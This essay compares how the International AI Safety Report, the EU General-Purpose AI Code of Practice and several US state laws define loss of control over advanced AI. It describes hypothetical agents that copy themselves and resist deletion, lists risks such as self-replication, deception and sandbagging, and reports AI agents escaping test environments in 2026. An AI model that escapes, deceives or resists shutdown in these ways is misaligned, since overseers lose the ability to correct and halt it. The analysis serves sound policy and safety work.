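# Definitions of loss of control over advanced AI, compared with aviation, nuclear safety and cybersecurity

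## The International AI Safety Report and the path back to control

Laws, scientific reports and research papers warn of "loss of control" over advanced AI, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. One influential definition is in the International AI Safety Report, which reviews what researchers know about the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI (AI that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as the large models behind chatbots). Governments asked for the report at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project and is ultimately responsible for the text. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), had more than 30 writers. Outside specialists commented on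 early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, companies and civil society groups. The writers decided which comments to adopt and had full discretion over the final text.

Governments chose many of the reviewers, but no government had to agree to the wording. The report makes no policy recommendations, and its definition of loss of control imposes no duties on anyone. Its authority comes from the breadth of the consultation. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) surveys existing definitions and identifies the report's definition and the one in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as the two most consensus-based. The EU definition does not mention recovery.

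### Two wordings

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines a loss of control scenario as one in which at least one general-purpose AI system has "come to operate outside of anyone's control", "with no clear path to regaining control". In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues kept the first part of this definition almost word for word but replaced the second with the condition that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

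The 2025 edition defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt its behaviour when it acts in unwanted ways. The opening of the definition of loss of control therefore requires that no one has this ability. If thieves copy a model from its developer and run it for their own ends, the developer has lost control of that copy but the thieves have gained it, so neither edition's definition applies.

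The editions differ in their condition about regaining control. The 2025 condition is that there is no clear path back. A clear path has to exist and people have to be able to see it, so the condition is met when there is no way to regain control, or when there is a way that nobody knows. The 2026 condition is met when regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, whether or not anyone knows how to do it.

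Suppose an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions by itself, has copied itself into data centres on several continents and reinstalls itself wherever engineers delete it. The engineers know they could stop it by cutting the power to every data centre at once and leaving it off until they had wiped the machines, but hospitals, banks and food distribution would fail in the meantime. Few people living through this would call it anything other than loss of control. The 2026 wording counts it as such, but the 2025 wording, taken literally, does not, because the engineers have a clear path back to control.

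Suppose one short, malformed message would halt every copy of the same agent, but nobody has discovered this flaw. The 2025 wording applies because no path to regaining control is in sight. The 2026 wording, again taken literally, does not apply, because control could be regained by sending the message, which costs nothing.

| Remedy | "No clear path" (2025) | "Extremely costly or impossible" (2026) |
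|---|---|---|
| Known and cheap | Not loss of control | Not loss of control |
| Known but ruinously expensive | Not loss of control | Loss of control |
| Cheap but undiscovered | Loss of control | Not loss of control |
| None exists | Loss of control | Loss of control |

A defender of either wording can soften these verdicts. "Clear" can mean unobstructed as well as visible, and a path that runs through the collapse of the food supply is not unobstructed. Stix and colleagues lean towards this sense, taking the 2025 condition to require that recovery be at least very difficult and costly, if not impossible. Under the other wording, the cost of regaining control might include the cost of finding out how. If thousands of engineers need five years to find the flaw, the packet becomes a costly remedy. One can also call a remedy impossible while nobody is in a position to apply it. Read generously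 enough, the two wordings can cover the same cases.

That charitable reading has to be argued for each time, but in the 2026 edition it is no longer necessary on one point. In November 2025, Charlotte Stix and colleagues complained that "no clear path" left open whether a scenario counted as loss of control if recovery was extremely difficult and costly but still possible. The 2026 definition, published three months later, includes scenarios where regaining control is "extremely costly". Stix belonged to the 2026 edition's writing group, which may or may not explain the change. In their section on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues list updates about AI capabilities but not the new wording. They also give no figure or rough scale for "extremely costly".

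### At the onset or in hindsight

Both conditions belong to definitions of scenarios, which the 2025 edition calls hypothetical and future. The writer of a scenario decides how it ends, so the timing of judging whether the conditions are met is not a problem. It becomes a problem when someone applies the definition to a real event.

Suppose an agent escapes its operators' control on a Monday. Under the 2025 wording, they can judge whether this counts as a loss of control the same day, or at least as soon as they have asked around, since people can generally tell whether they know a way to regain control. If nobody knows a way until a researcher finds a fix on Thursday, the loss of control lasted from Monday to Thursday, and a historian writing a year later can still describe it that way.

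Under the 2026 wording, operators facing an incident on Monday can only predict whether it will count as a loss of control. If a fix on Thursday restores control at little cost, the incident never was one, even if it seemed so at the time. Operators can confirm that regaining control is "extremely costly" only after the cost has been incurred. They can never confirm that it is "impossible", because one recovery would refute that claim, but no number of failed attempts can establish it. Humanity could fail to stop a system for a century and still not know whether regaining control was impossible or only extremely costly.

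The 2026 definition can be used in an emergency if its condition is read as a forecast that, on the best estimate available, regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. But this reading makes the definition depend again on what people know at the time, which the new wording had seemed to avoid. Read this way, it would mostly give the same result as the 2025 definition when a remedy exists but has not been discovered, though the two would still differ when a remedy is known but ruinous.

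### Meaning and scope in the 2026 edition

Section 2.2.2 of the 2026 edition, on loss of control, also leaves unclear whether difficulty of recovery is part of the term's meaning or only limits which cases the section discusses.

The section begins with the definition, and the first lines of the main text nearly repeat it. Two paragraphs later, Bengio and colleagues note that scenarios differ in how severe and widespread their effects are and in how fast they unfold, and say that they focus on "particularly severe scenarios where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible". This is odd if every loss of control is, by definition, extremely costly or impossible to reverse. The sentence seems to leave room for milder losses of control, which people could reverse without extreme cost and which the section doesn't cover. A few lines later, they refer to the loss of control scenarios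 "discussed here", as though there were others.

The text as a whole supports a different reading. The sentence directly follows a remark about severity, and it narrows the section to severe cases. A loss of control can be irreversible without causing great harm, a point the series has made from the start. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) states that an irreversible loss of control over some systems "is not necessarily catastrophic". The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 draws an analogy with computer viruses, which have long spread in large numbers, and almost irreversibly, without bringing down the internet. A general-purpose AI system that persisted in the same way, as a nuisance that was impossible to eradicate, would meet the 2026 condition. It would be a loss of control, but the word "severe" would exclude it from the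 section.

On this reading, loss of control means that control is hard to recover, while the severity of the harm only determines which cases the section covers. This reading has the advantage of taking the definition literally both times. But the drafting is loose, and someone who quotes only the sentence about scope could take loss of control to be broader than the definition at the head of the section.

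The same passage separates loss of control from the everyday failures of current systems, which Bengio and colleagues discuss in a section on reliability. Their loss of control scenarios would require AI systems with much greater capabilities, a tendency to use those capabilities against human oversight, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. These three factors explain how such a scenario could come about, but they are not part of the definition, and the second fits only one kind of loss of control.

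### Active and passive loss of control

A footnote in the 2026 edition restricts the section to active loss of control. The distinction between active and passive loss of control goes back to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by obscuring what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems and oversight weakens. The decisions may be too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to follow, or people may trust the systems so much that they stop checking their work. Competition can also push companies and governments to delegate more, since those that delegate less than their rivals may fall behind. Part of the evidence comes from research on automation bias, the tendency to rely complacently on a machine's recommendations.

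A diagram in the 2025 edition further divides active loss of control by whether somebody designed or instructed the system to undermine control. Someone who wants to do harm, or who believes that humanity should give way to superior machines, might tell a capable system to resist interference and ignore all later requests. This would still be a loss of control in the report's sense, because once the instruction had taken effect, even the person who gave it could not withdraw it. The 2025 edition notes that most research is about unintentional loss of control, which is caused by misalignment, a mismatch between the goals an AI pursues and those its developers or users intend.

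Passive loss of control does not fit well with the report's own definition of control. If control is an ability, people who have stopped exercising it may still have it. A hospital whose doctors approve every AI recommendation unread could order them to start reading tomorrow. The 2025 edition describes decisions that are too opaque, complex or fast "to allow for or incentivise meaningful oversight". People lose the ability to control a system that does not allow for oversight, but if they merely have no incentive to oversee it, they keep that ability and have a clear path back. Read literally, the definition counts delegation as loss of control only when it is hard to undo, for example because the doctors have forgotten how to diagnose or the hospital can no longer run without the system. The footnote in the 2026 edition is looser. It describes passive loss of control as the undermining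 of human control through over-reliance on AI, and does not mention recovery.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) adopt the distinction and connect it with recovery. They study only unintentional active loss of control involving systems that seek power. By this they mean that a system pursuing almost any goal has reason to gather resources, preserve itself and resist interference. They chose this focus because they consider a system that actively resists correction "qualitatively harder to recover from" than one that is merely unpredictable.

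This comparison is persuasive but incomplete. An unpredictable system does not work against the people repairing it, but the comparison leaves out the passive case, which Uuk and colleagues exclude from their study. A society that depends on AI for its food and electricity may be unable to switch it off even if the AI does not resist, and there may be no single system whose correction would fix the problem. Both resistance and dependence make control hard to regain, and neither edition's definition requires one rather than the other.

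### The statements from Singapore and Shanghai

The older wording remained in use after February 2026. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference of AI scientists, companies and governments in Singapore in April 2025. In it, loss of control refers to scenarios in which advanced AI systems, "such as AGI", come to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can. A second conference followed in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026), published that July, dropped the mention of AGI and kept "no clear path to regaining control".

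They almost certainly knew of the alternative, since they present their text as a complement to the International AI Safety Report and cite its 2026 edition. Bengio sat on their steering committee, and Sören Mindermann had been his scientific adviser for that edition. Overlapping groups of people have thus been using two definitions with different conditions for recovery since July 2026. Most likely, nobody regarded the difference as important, and for describing a research agenda it probably is not.

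In other respects the Singapore text is broader than section 2.2.2 of the report. Casper and Mindermann include both cases in which people passively cede control and cases in which AI systems undermine it in pursuit of their own goals. They add the deliberate release of highly autonomous systems and the gradual growth of AI influence over economies, cultures and governments. Their glossary also differs in treating control as something people do: monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where necessary. On this definition, control ends when people stop doing these things, so passive loss of control counts as loss of control without further argument. Only the condition about the path back then distinguishes a loss of control from a lapse of attention.

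A statement from the fourth meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, held in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025, drops the condition about recovery. Bengio and three other computer scientists began this series of meetings in 2023. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the statement, lists Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Yao among the other signatories in its newsletter *Special Edition* (2025). The statement warns that future systems may deceive people and escape human control. It calls for safety assurances from developers, red lines that others can verify, and research on AI that is safe by design.

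The Shanghai description, as Stix and colleagues quote it, begins exactly like the 2025 edition of the report, with general-purpose AI systems that come to operate outside anyone's control, but continues "posing catastrophic and existential risks". It therefore requires danger instead of irrecoverability, which changes which cases count. A system that threatens for three days to set off a pandemic, until engineers complete a shutdown they had planned in advance, falls under the Shanghai description but under neither edition of the report. The ineradicable pest falls under both editions but not under the Shanghai description.

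The word "posing" is also ambiguous. It may limit loss of control to dangerous cases, or it may mean that any AI outside human control is a catastrophic risk. The second reading is at least as likely as the first, because the statement was meant to raise an alarm. The next declaration in the series does not settle the question. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), it is mainly about cyberattacks and biological misuse, and it mentions potential loss of control among longer-term challenges.

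### Gruetzemacher's classes of incident

The new wording has had at least one practical use. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a May 2026 paper by Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, adopts the report's definition for emergency planning. Its scheme first separates incidents in which regaining control is "extremely costly" from those in which it is "impossible", because the two call for different preparations.

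A response plan is useful only if regaining control is possible, even if extremely costly. Responders first contain the system by cutting it off from the data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots it needs to operate. They then have to remove the threat before lifting the containment, because otherwise the danger would return. Recovery comes last. If regaining control is impossible, the only useful work is done before control is lost.

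Gruetzemacher then divides the extremely costly incidents into adversarial and accidental ones. Adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system intentionally resists human control, is close to the report's active kind. The accidental class is wider than the passive one. It includes overdependence on AI, but also groups of AI agents that interact too fast for people to intervene or that fall into an unplanned competition for energy or money. He recommends escalating measures against an adversary, with officials authorising each one separately, and circuit breakers for accidents, which are automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. He treats the two differently because an adversary adapts to countermeasures, whereas an accident stops once the connections that drive it are broken. This claim about accidents holds for runaway trading between agents, but not obviously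 for his own example of a society that has lost its survival skills and cannot collectively decide to switch the systems off.

A further scale, running from 0 to 2, matches the measures to the severity of the incident. At Class 2 they include shutting down critical infrastructure and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse, which is the clearest case of a remedy that is known but ruinous. At Class 0 they include closer monitoring, isolating particular systems and automated kill switches. Class 0 fits poorly with the definition the scheme rests on, because Gruetzemacher attributes extreme costs only to Class 1 and Class 2 incidents. An incident that ends at Class 0 has therefore ended without extreme costs, and in hindsight it was not a loss of control in the 2026 sense. Class 0 makes sense if calling an incident a loss of control is an early forecast of where it would have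 led.

Gruetzemacher also writes that the report's definition suits him because it limits loss of control to cases that pose catastrophic or existential risk. Yet in a footnote to that definition, he says that cases in which control is impossible to regain "will not always lead to extinction or catastrophe". He expects these cases to vary in severity and to lead to futures that are worse than they might have been, from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity, and that last indefinitely. The two remarks are consistent if a case can pose a risk of catastrophe that never comes about. The footnote is closer to the report, whose definition contains no threshold of harm. People who permanently lose control can no longer correct the outcome, but they may survive it, even if they have little say.

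The boundary between Gruetzemacher's two main classes can also move, because whether control can be regained depends partly on the system and partly on what people have built around it. He proposes power shutdown controls that only people can physically operate, and hardware that refuses to run autonomous systems without cryptographic authorisation. These measures rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a far more intelligent system could not get around. He argues that with them in place, an otherwise irreversible incident becomes extremely costly to reverse. The same AI system, behaving in the same way, could therefore fall into different classes in two countries if only one of them had invested in these measures.

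## The EU Code of Practice and the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model

The EU defines loss of control as people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down an AI model, with no condition about regaining control. The definition is in an appendix to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, published on 10 July 2025. Companies that build the most capable models use the Code to show that they comply with EU law, so this definition has practical consequences that the one in the International AI Safety Report lacks.

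### The Code and the AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI, adopted in 2024. Its Article 55 applies only to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable models of their time. These providers must assess and reduce their models' systemic risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The Act states these duties briefly, and the Code details how providers can fulfil them.

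The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. A company that signs can point to its adherence as a sign of compliance. One that does not sign has the same duties under the Act and must prove compliance in some other way. Even for signatories, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", according to Samwald, Bengio and colleagues in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. They led the drafting of the safety and security chapter, which contains the definition. Yoshua Bengio also had a leading part in the International AI Safety Report.

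The chapter concerns few companies. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic risk rules. They worried that the Act's threshold would soon cover far more. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and hundreds of models may exceed that threshold within a few years.

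Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta had not signed by the end of July 2026. Meta is therefore free to argue for another definition of loss of control, but probably not to ignore the risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, and does not distinguish between signatories and other providers.

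The Code lists loss of control as one of four "specified systemic risks". The others are cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must assess all four, even if it considers one irrelevant to the model. For each, it has to write scenarios in which the risk occurs, test the model, estimate the risk and judge whether it is acceptable. If it is not, the signatory adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

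### The definition word by word

Appendix 1.4 of the chapter defines the category as the risks that arise from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

The definition is about risks, so it describes something to assess in advance. Risk in the AI Act combines the probability of harm with its severity. The quoted words are the closest the Code comes to defining loss of control itself, and they don't include harm. For example, if nobody could switch off a model that only computed digits of pi, humans would have lost one of the listed abilities, but the loss would create little risk.

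"Humans" in the Code's definition could mean anyone, or only the people who are supposed to be in charge. If a model is stolen and only the thieves can shut down the copy, humans still have control on the first reading, as they do under the International AI Safety Report, but not on the second. The first reading fits better, because the Code covers theft mainly under a separate commitment on security.

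The definition refers to humans losing an "ability", so passive loss of control meets it only once people can no longer take control back, much as under the International AI Safety Report. The definition probably also covers a model that was unmanageable from its first day. Read literally, "losing" suggests that people once had the ability, but the chapter calls for purposive interpretation, which means reading a rule in the light of its aim, and a regulator is unlikely to accept the argument that nobody lost control of such a model.

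"Reliably" widens the definition more than any other word. It applies to all three verbs, so a shutdown command that works nine times out of ten would not be enough, and neither would instructions that a model usually follows. Today's models all ignore or misread instructions at times, and the Code sets no failure rate at which direction stops being reliable. Samwald and colleagues list "lack of performance reliability" elsewhere, as a possible source of systemic risk in general. They presumably did not regard every wrong answer as a loss of control, but the wording allows that reading.

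The word "or" makes the loss of any one ability sufficient for loss of control. A model that engineers can switch off but cannot steer would count, as would one that follows orders but resists retraining. The definition could also be read more narrowly, as requiring the loss of all three abilities, since someone who has lost the ability to walk or talk has usually lost both. But the wider reading fits better with "resistance to goal modification", one of the sources of risk listed after the definition, which affects the ability to modify a model and need not affect the other two. The wider reading also suits the chapter's purpose better. It makes the Code differ sharply from the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, where people who can watch a system and halt it still have control.

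The definition ends with "a model". The AI Act distinguishes a model, which is the trained core, from a system, which is the product that a company builds around it, such as a chatbot. The chapter applies only to models, although companies must take into account the software and computing power that a model is likely to have access to. In risk assessment, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including those with few safeguards or none. Shutting down a model in this sense could mean stopping every copy of every version. No one can do that after a developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, even though each user can stop their own copy. Read literally, the definition would mean that humans lose the ability to shut down a model whenever its weights are published. This is very unlikely to be the intended meaning, since the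 Code lists "release and distribution strategies" only as a factor that may contribute to risk.

The definition also fits some accidents badly because it refers to a single model. When agents from several companies interact too fast for anyone to intervene, people have lost control of the combined system, even though each company may still be able to direct, modify and shut down its own model. The Code of Practice lists conflict and poor coordination between models among the general sources of systemic risk, but does not mention them in its definition of loss of control.

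The second sentence of the definition names eight sources from which the risk may emerge:

- a mismatch between the model and what humans intend or value
- reasoning about itself
- copying itself
- making itself more capable
- deceiving others
- resisting changes to its goals
- seeking power
- building or improving other AI by itself

Reasoning about itself, the least familiar item, includes a model's ability to detect whether it is being tested. Deception covers behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, such as deliberately underperforming in an evaluation. The word "may" leaves the list open, and no item on it is a necessary condition. All eight items are features of the model, so the list omits complacency and competitive pressure, which the International AI Safety Report gives as causes of passive loss of control. A longer list in Appendix 1.3 covers these only indirectly,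 by including the level of human oversight.

### The wording before July 2025

The phrase has a precursor in Recital 110 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory preamble, which gives examples of systemic risk. The European Commission paraphrases one of them as "unintended issues of control over autonomous general-purpose AI models". The July 2025 definition omits "unintended", so it also covers a model that somebody has deliberately built or instructed to resist control. Because it omits "autonomous" as well, it covers a model that waits for instructions and then fails to follow them reliably.

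Loss of control was probably one of the Code's risk categories by March 2025, when the chairs presented the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, based a model safety framework mainly on that draft, and the framework lists the same four risks as the final Code, including loss of control. The chairs said they had focused on streamlining and clarifying the text, and they left further changes to one last round of drafting.

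### Recovery as a contributing characteristic

The Code does mention recoverability, but in Appendix 1.2, which covers the nature of systemic risks in general. The appendix separates essential characteristics from contributing ones. The three essential characteristics all come from the AI Act. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it must have a significant impact on the Union market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale across the value chain (the series of companies that build on a model).

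The six contributing characteristics are that a risk grows with a model's capabilities, that it grows with the model's reach, that it can materialise faster than people can respond, that it can set off other risks, that a few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm, and that it is "difficult or impossible to reverse". Samwald and colleagues explain the sixth as changes that are permanent, or that persist and take extraordinary effort, resources or time to remedy.

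This condition is similar to one in the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which requires that regaining control be "extremely costly or impossible". The report's condition applies to control, while the Code's applies to the changes that a risk brings about, so it would include permanent damage by a model that engineers had switched off within the hour. The Code's condition also has a much weaker role, because a risk can be systemic without being hard to reverse. It isn't needed for loss of control, which the Code already lists among the four risks that every signatory must assess, so no company can drop loss of control from its assessment by showing that it could always recover.

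### Minor failures and the Union market

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Charlotte Stix and her co-authors nevertheless argue that minor failures fall outside the Code's definition, because the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, and a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the Union market. An agent that ignores a stop command for a minute and deletes a few files would not meet that threshold.

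The Code gives this argument some support. Significant impact is one of the essential characteristics, and the chapter's rule for cases of doubt is to interpret the appendix in light of the Act's definition of systemic risk. That rule applies here because the meaning of "reliably" is open to considerable doubt.

But the Act's requirement of significant impact applies to a risk as a whole, not to each event. A risk covers everything that might happen, weighted by how likely and how bad it is. Flooding can be a significant risk to a town even if most floods there only wet a few cellars, and those minor floods still count as floods. Similarly, a minute of disobedience by an agent may be a small instance of a systemic risk. The literal text of Appendix 1.4 sets no minimum harm or duration. Signatories must also consider near misses when they identify risks, so they cannot dismiss small failures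 as irrelevant.

Stix and her co-authors are right that a company has no legal duty to treat each small failure as a systemic risk in itself, but such a failure could still be a loss of control. The European Commission has since used the phrase for events as well as risks. According to the Commission, its scientific panel met on 9 October 2026 to discuss "incidents of loss of control of models". The panel advises on enforcement, and its 60 members include Bengio, Samwald and Stix. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, spoke of "a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market", as quoted in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. The words after "control" would be redundant if every loss of control had a significant effect on the market by definition. Regnier's wording is weak evidence about a legal text, but it fits the literal reading.

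### Serious incidents

Companies must report an event if it is a "serious incident"; being a loss of control is not enough by itself. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition in Article 3(49) of the AI Act: an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

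The Code adds deadlines for signatories, which run from when a company learns that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start them.

| Outcome | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying of model weights out of secure storage | 5 days |
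| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The company must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution. An incident counts as resolved when the company has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, "if possible", and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks, so an incident that caused permanent harm can still count as resolved.

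Serious incidents only partly overlap with losses of control. If a criminal directs a model to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient dies, the developer has to report a serious incident, even though the model did exactly what a human told it to do. If a model escapes all human direction for a day and harms nobody, it may be a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have materialised but did not. Near misses do not need a separate report. The five-day category covers some losses of control that have not yet caused further harm. For example, a model that copies its own weights out of secure storage causes a reportable breach.

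The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*). The European Commission (2025) had also issued draft guidance on serious incidents that September, but it covers high-risk AI systems, which have a separate reporting duty under Article 73.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers of the most advanced models have had to comply with the rules since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, examine models and order companies to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's availability, or have it withdrawn or recalled, as the European Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever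 is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

That summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and into the systems of other organisations. Both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In late August the Commission used its new powers for the first time and sent some of the leading developers formal requests for information on how they protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models in use. If a company does not reply, the Commission can repeat the request and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

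By mid-October OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, found them insufficient. On 6 November it sent the two companies further questions about the incidents themselves. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that both had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also reports her saying that the companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission learned of some cases from the press.

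On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or possibly January. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

Whether the AI Act covers these incidents is disputed. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that legal experts were already questioning how far the Commission's powers extend in September. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, say that current rules do not apply to research, testing or development, and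 they want the gap closed. But *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases to the public.

In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official takes a middle position that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. However, the exemption ends when a company places a model on the market, and an escape does not obviously count as doing so. The Commission has a better case if the company was already selling the model it was testing, because the exemption covers only models not yet on the market.

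The Code is consistent with the Commission's position. Its signatories, who include both companies, recognise that they should assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development before it goes on the market. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law, and the Commission can fine companies only for breaching the Act. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. It would then have to prove only that the company had assessed the risk badly, not that anyone had lost control of a model.

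## Loss of control in American laws and bills

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI developers to report a loss of control that injures or kills someone, but none defines "loss of control". The fullest American definition is in a 2025 Senate bill that neither chamber has passed. Members of Congress proposed several more bills on advanced AI in 2026, and one copies California's reporting clause but drops the condition that someone be injured or killed.

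### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the number at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Every developer of such a "frontier model" must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, lists four kinds:

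- Someone accesses, modifies or copies out the model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Evaluations designed to elicit this behaviour don't count.

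Under that item, a developer must report a loss of control that injures even one person, including when the injury is minor. Property damage alone does not count, however large, so the developer would not have to report an agent that ran out of control and wiped a bank's records without hurting anybody.

The bank's losses could still count as a catastrophic risk that has materialised, but the threshold is much higher. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model "evading the control of its frontier developer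 or user".

The statute uses two expressions for a model out of control, "evading" and "loss of control", and defines neither. "Evading" implies that the model acts to escape control, which is close to what the International AI Safety Report calls active loss of control. "Loss of control" is broader and would also fit a model that people had stopped supervising. The legislature's findings, which explain the law but impose no duties, help only a little, by listing loss of control with AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks as an example of catastrophic risk.

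### What a developer has to decide

Suppose a warehouse robot that runs on a frontier model ignores a command to stop and breaks a worker's wrist before a colleague unplugs it. This is probably a loss of control under the EU's definition, because nobody could reliably direct the model. It is not one under either edition of the International AI Safety Report, because control was easy to regain by unplugging the robot. A developer in California has to choose between such readings within 15 days of discovering the incident.

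Chatbots raise the same problem more often. If a chatbot encourages self-harm despite being trained never to do so, and a user is injured, the developer failed to direct the model but could have switched it off at any time. If every such failure counts as a loss of control, so does a large share of harmful answers. The findings suggest that the legislature meant something more serious, but it set the threshold for this item at one injury rather than the catastrophic threshold of more than 50 people.

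A company probably could not avoid reporting by arguing that "loss of control", which the law leaves undefined, takes its meaning from specialist usage. The argument has some basis, since courts do consult specialist usage and the 2026 International AI Safety Report requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. But nobody can establish within 15 days that control is beyond recovery, and the legislature wanted the authorities to learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks".

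The injury condition also fits badly with the law's own emergency rule. When a developer finds that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, it has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. But a loss of control becomes a critical safety incident only after somebody has been hurt. If an agent escaped and was about to disable a hospital's ventilators, the law, read literally, would not require the developer to warn anyone until a patient was harmed, unless the agent had also deceived the developer.

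California may revise its reporting rules soon. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom recommended expanding incident reporting and giving the state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The annual review required by SB 53 covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not loss of control.

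### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois adopted California's clause on loss of control word for word, along with its clause on evading control and its thresholds for catastrophic risk. Neither the Assembly's text of the 2026 amendment to New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* nor Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds a definition of loss of control. Both also give courts less guidance on what the term means than California's law does, because New York's findings repeat California's sentence about catastrophic risks but omit its examples, which include loss of control, and the Illinois Act has no findings before its definitions.

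The copying was deliberate. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the amendment as bringing New York closer to California. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common model emerging among the states (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A developer can therefore adopt one reading of loss of control for all three states, but their courts need not agree with that reading or with each other.

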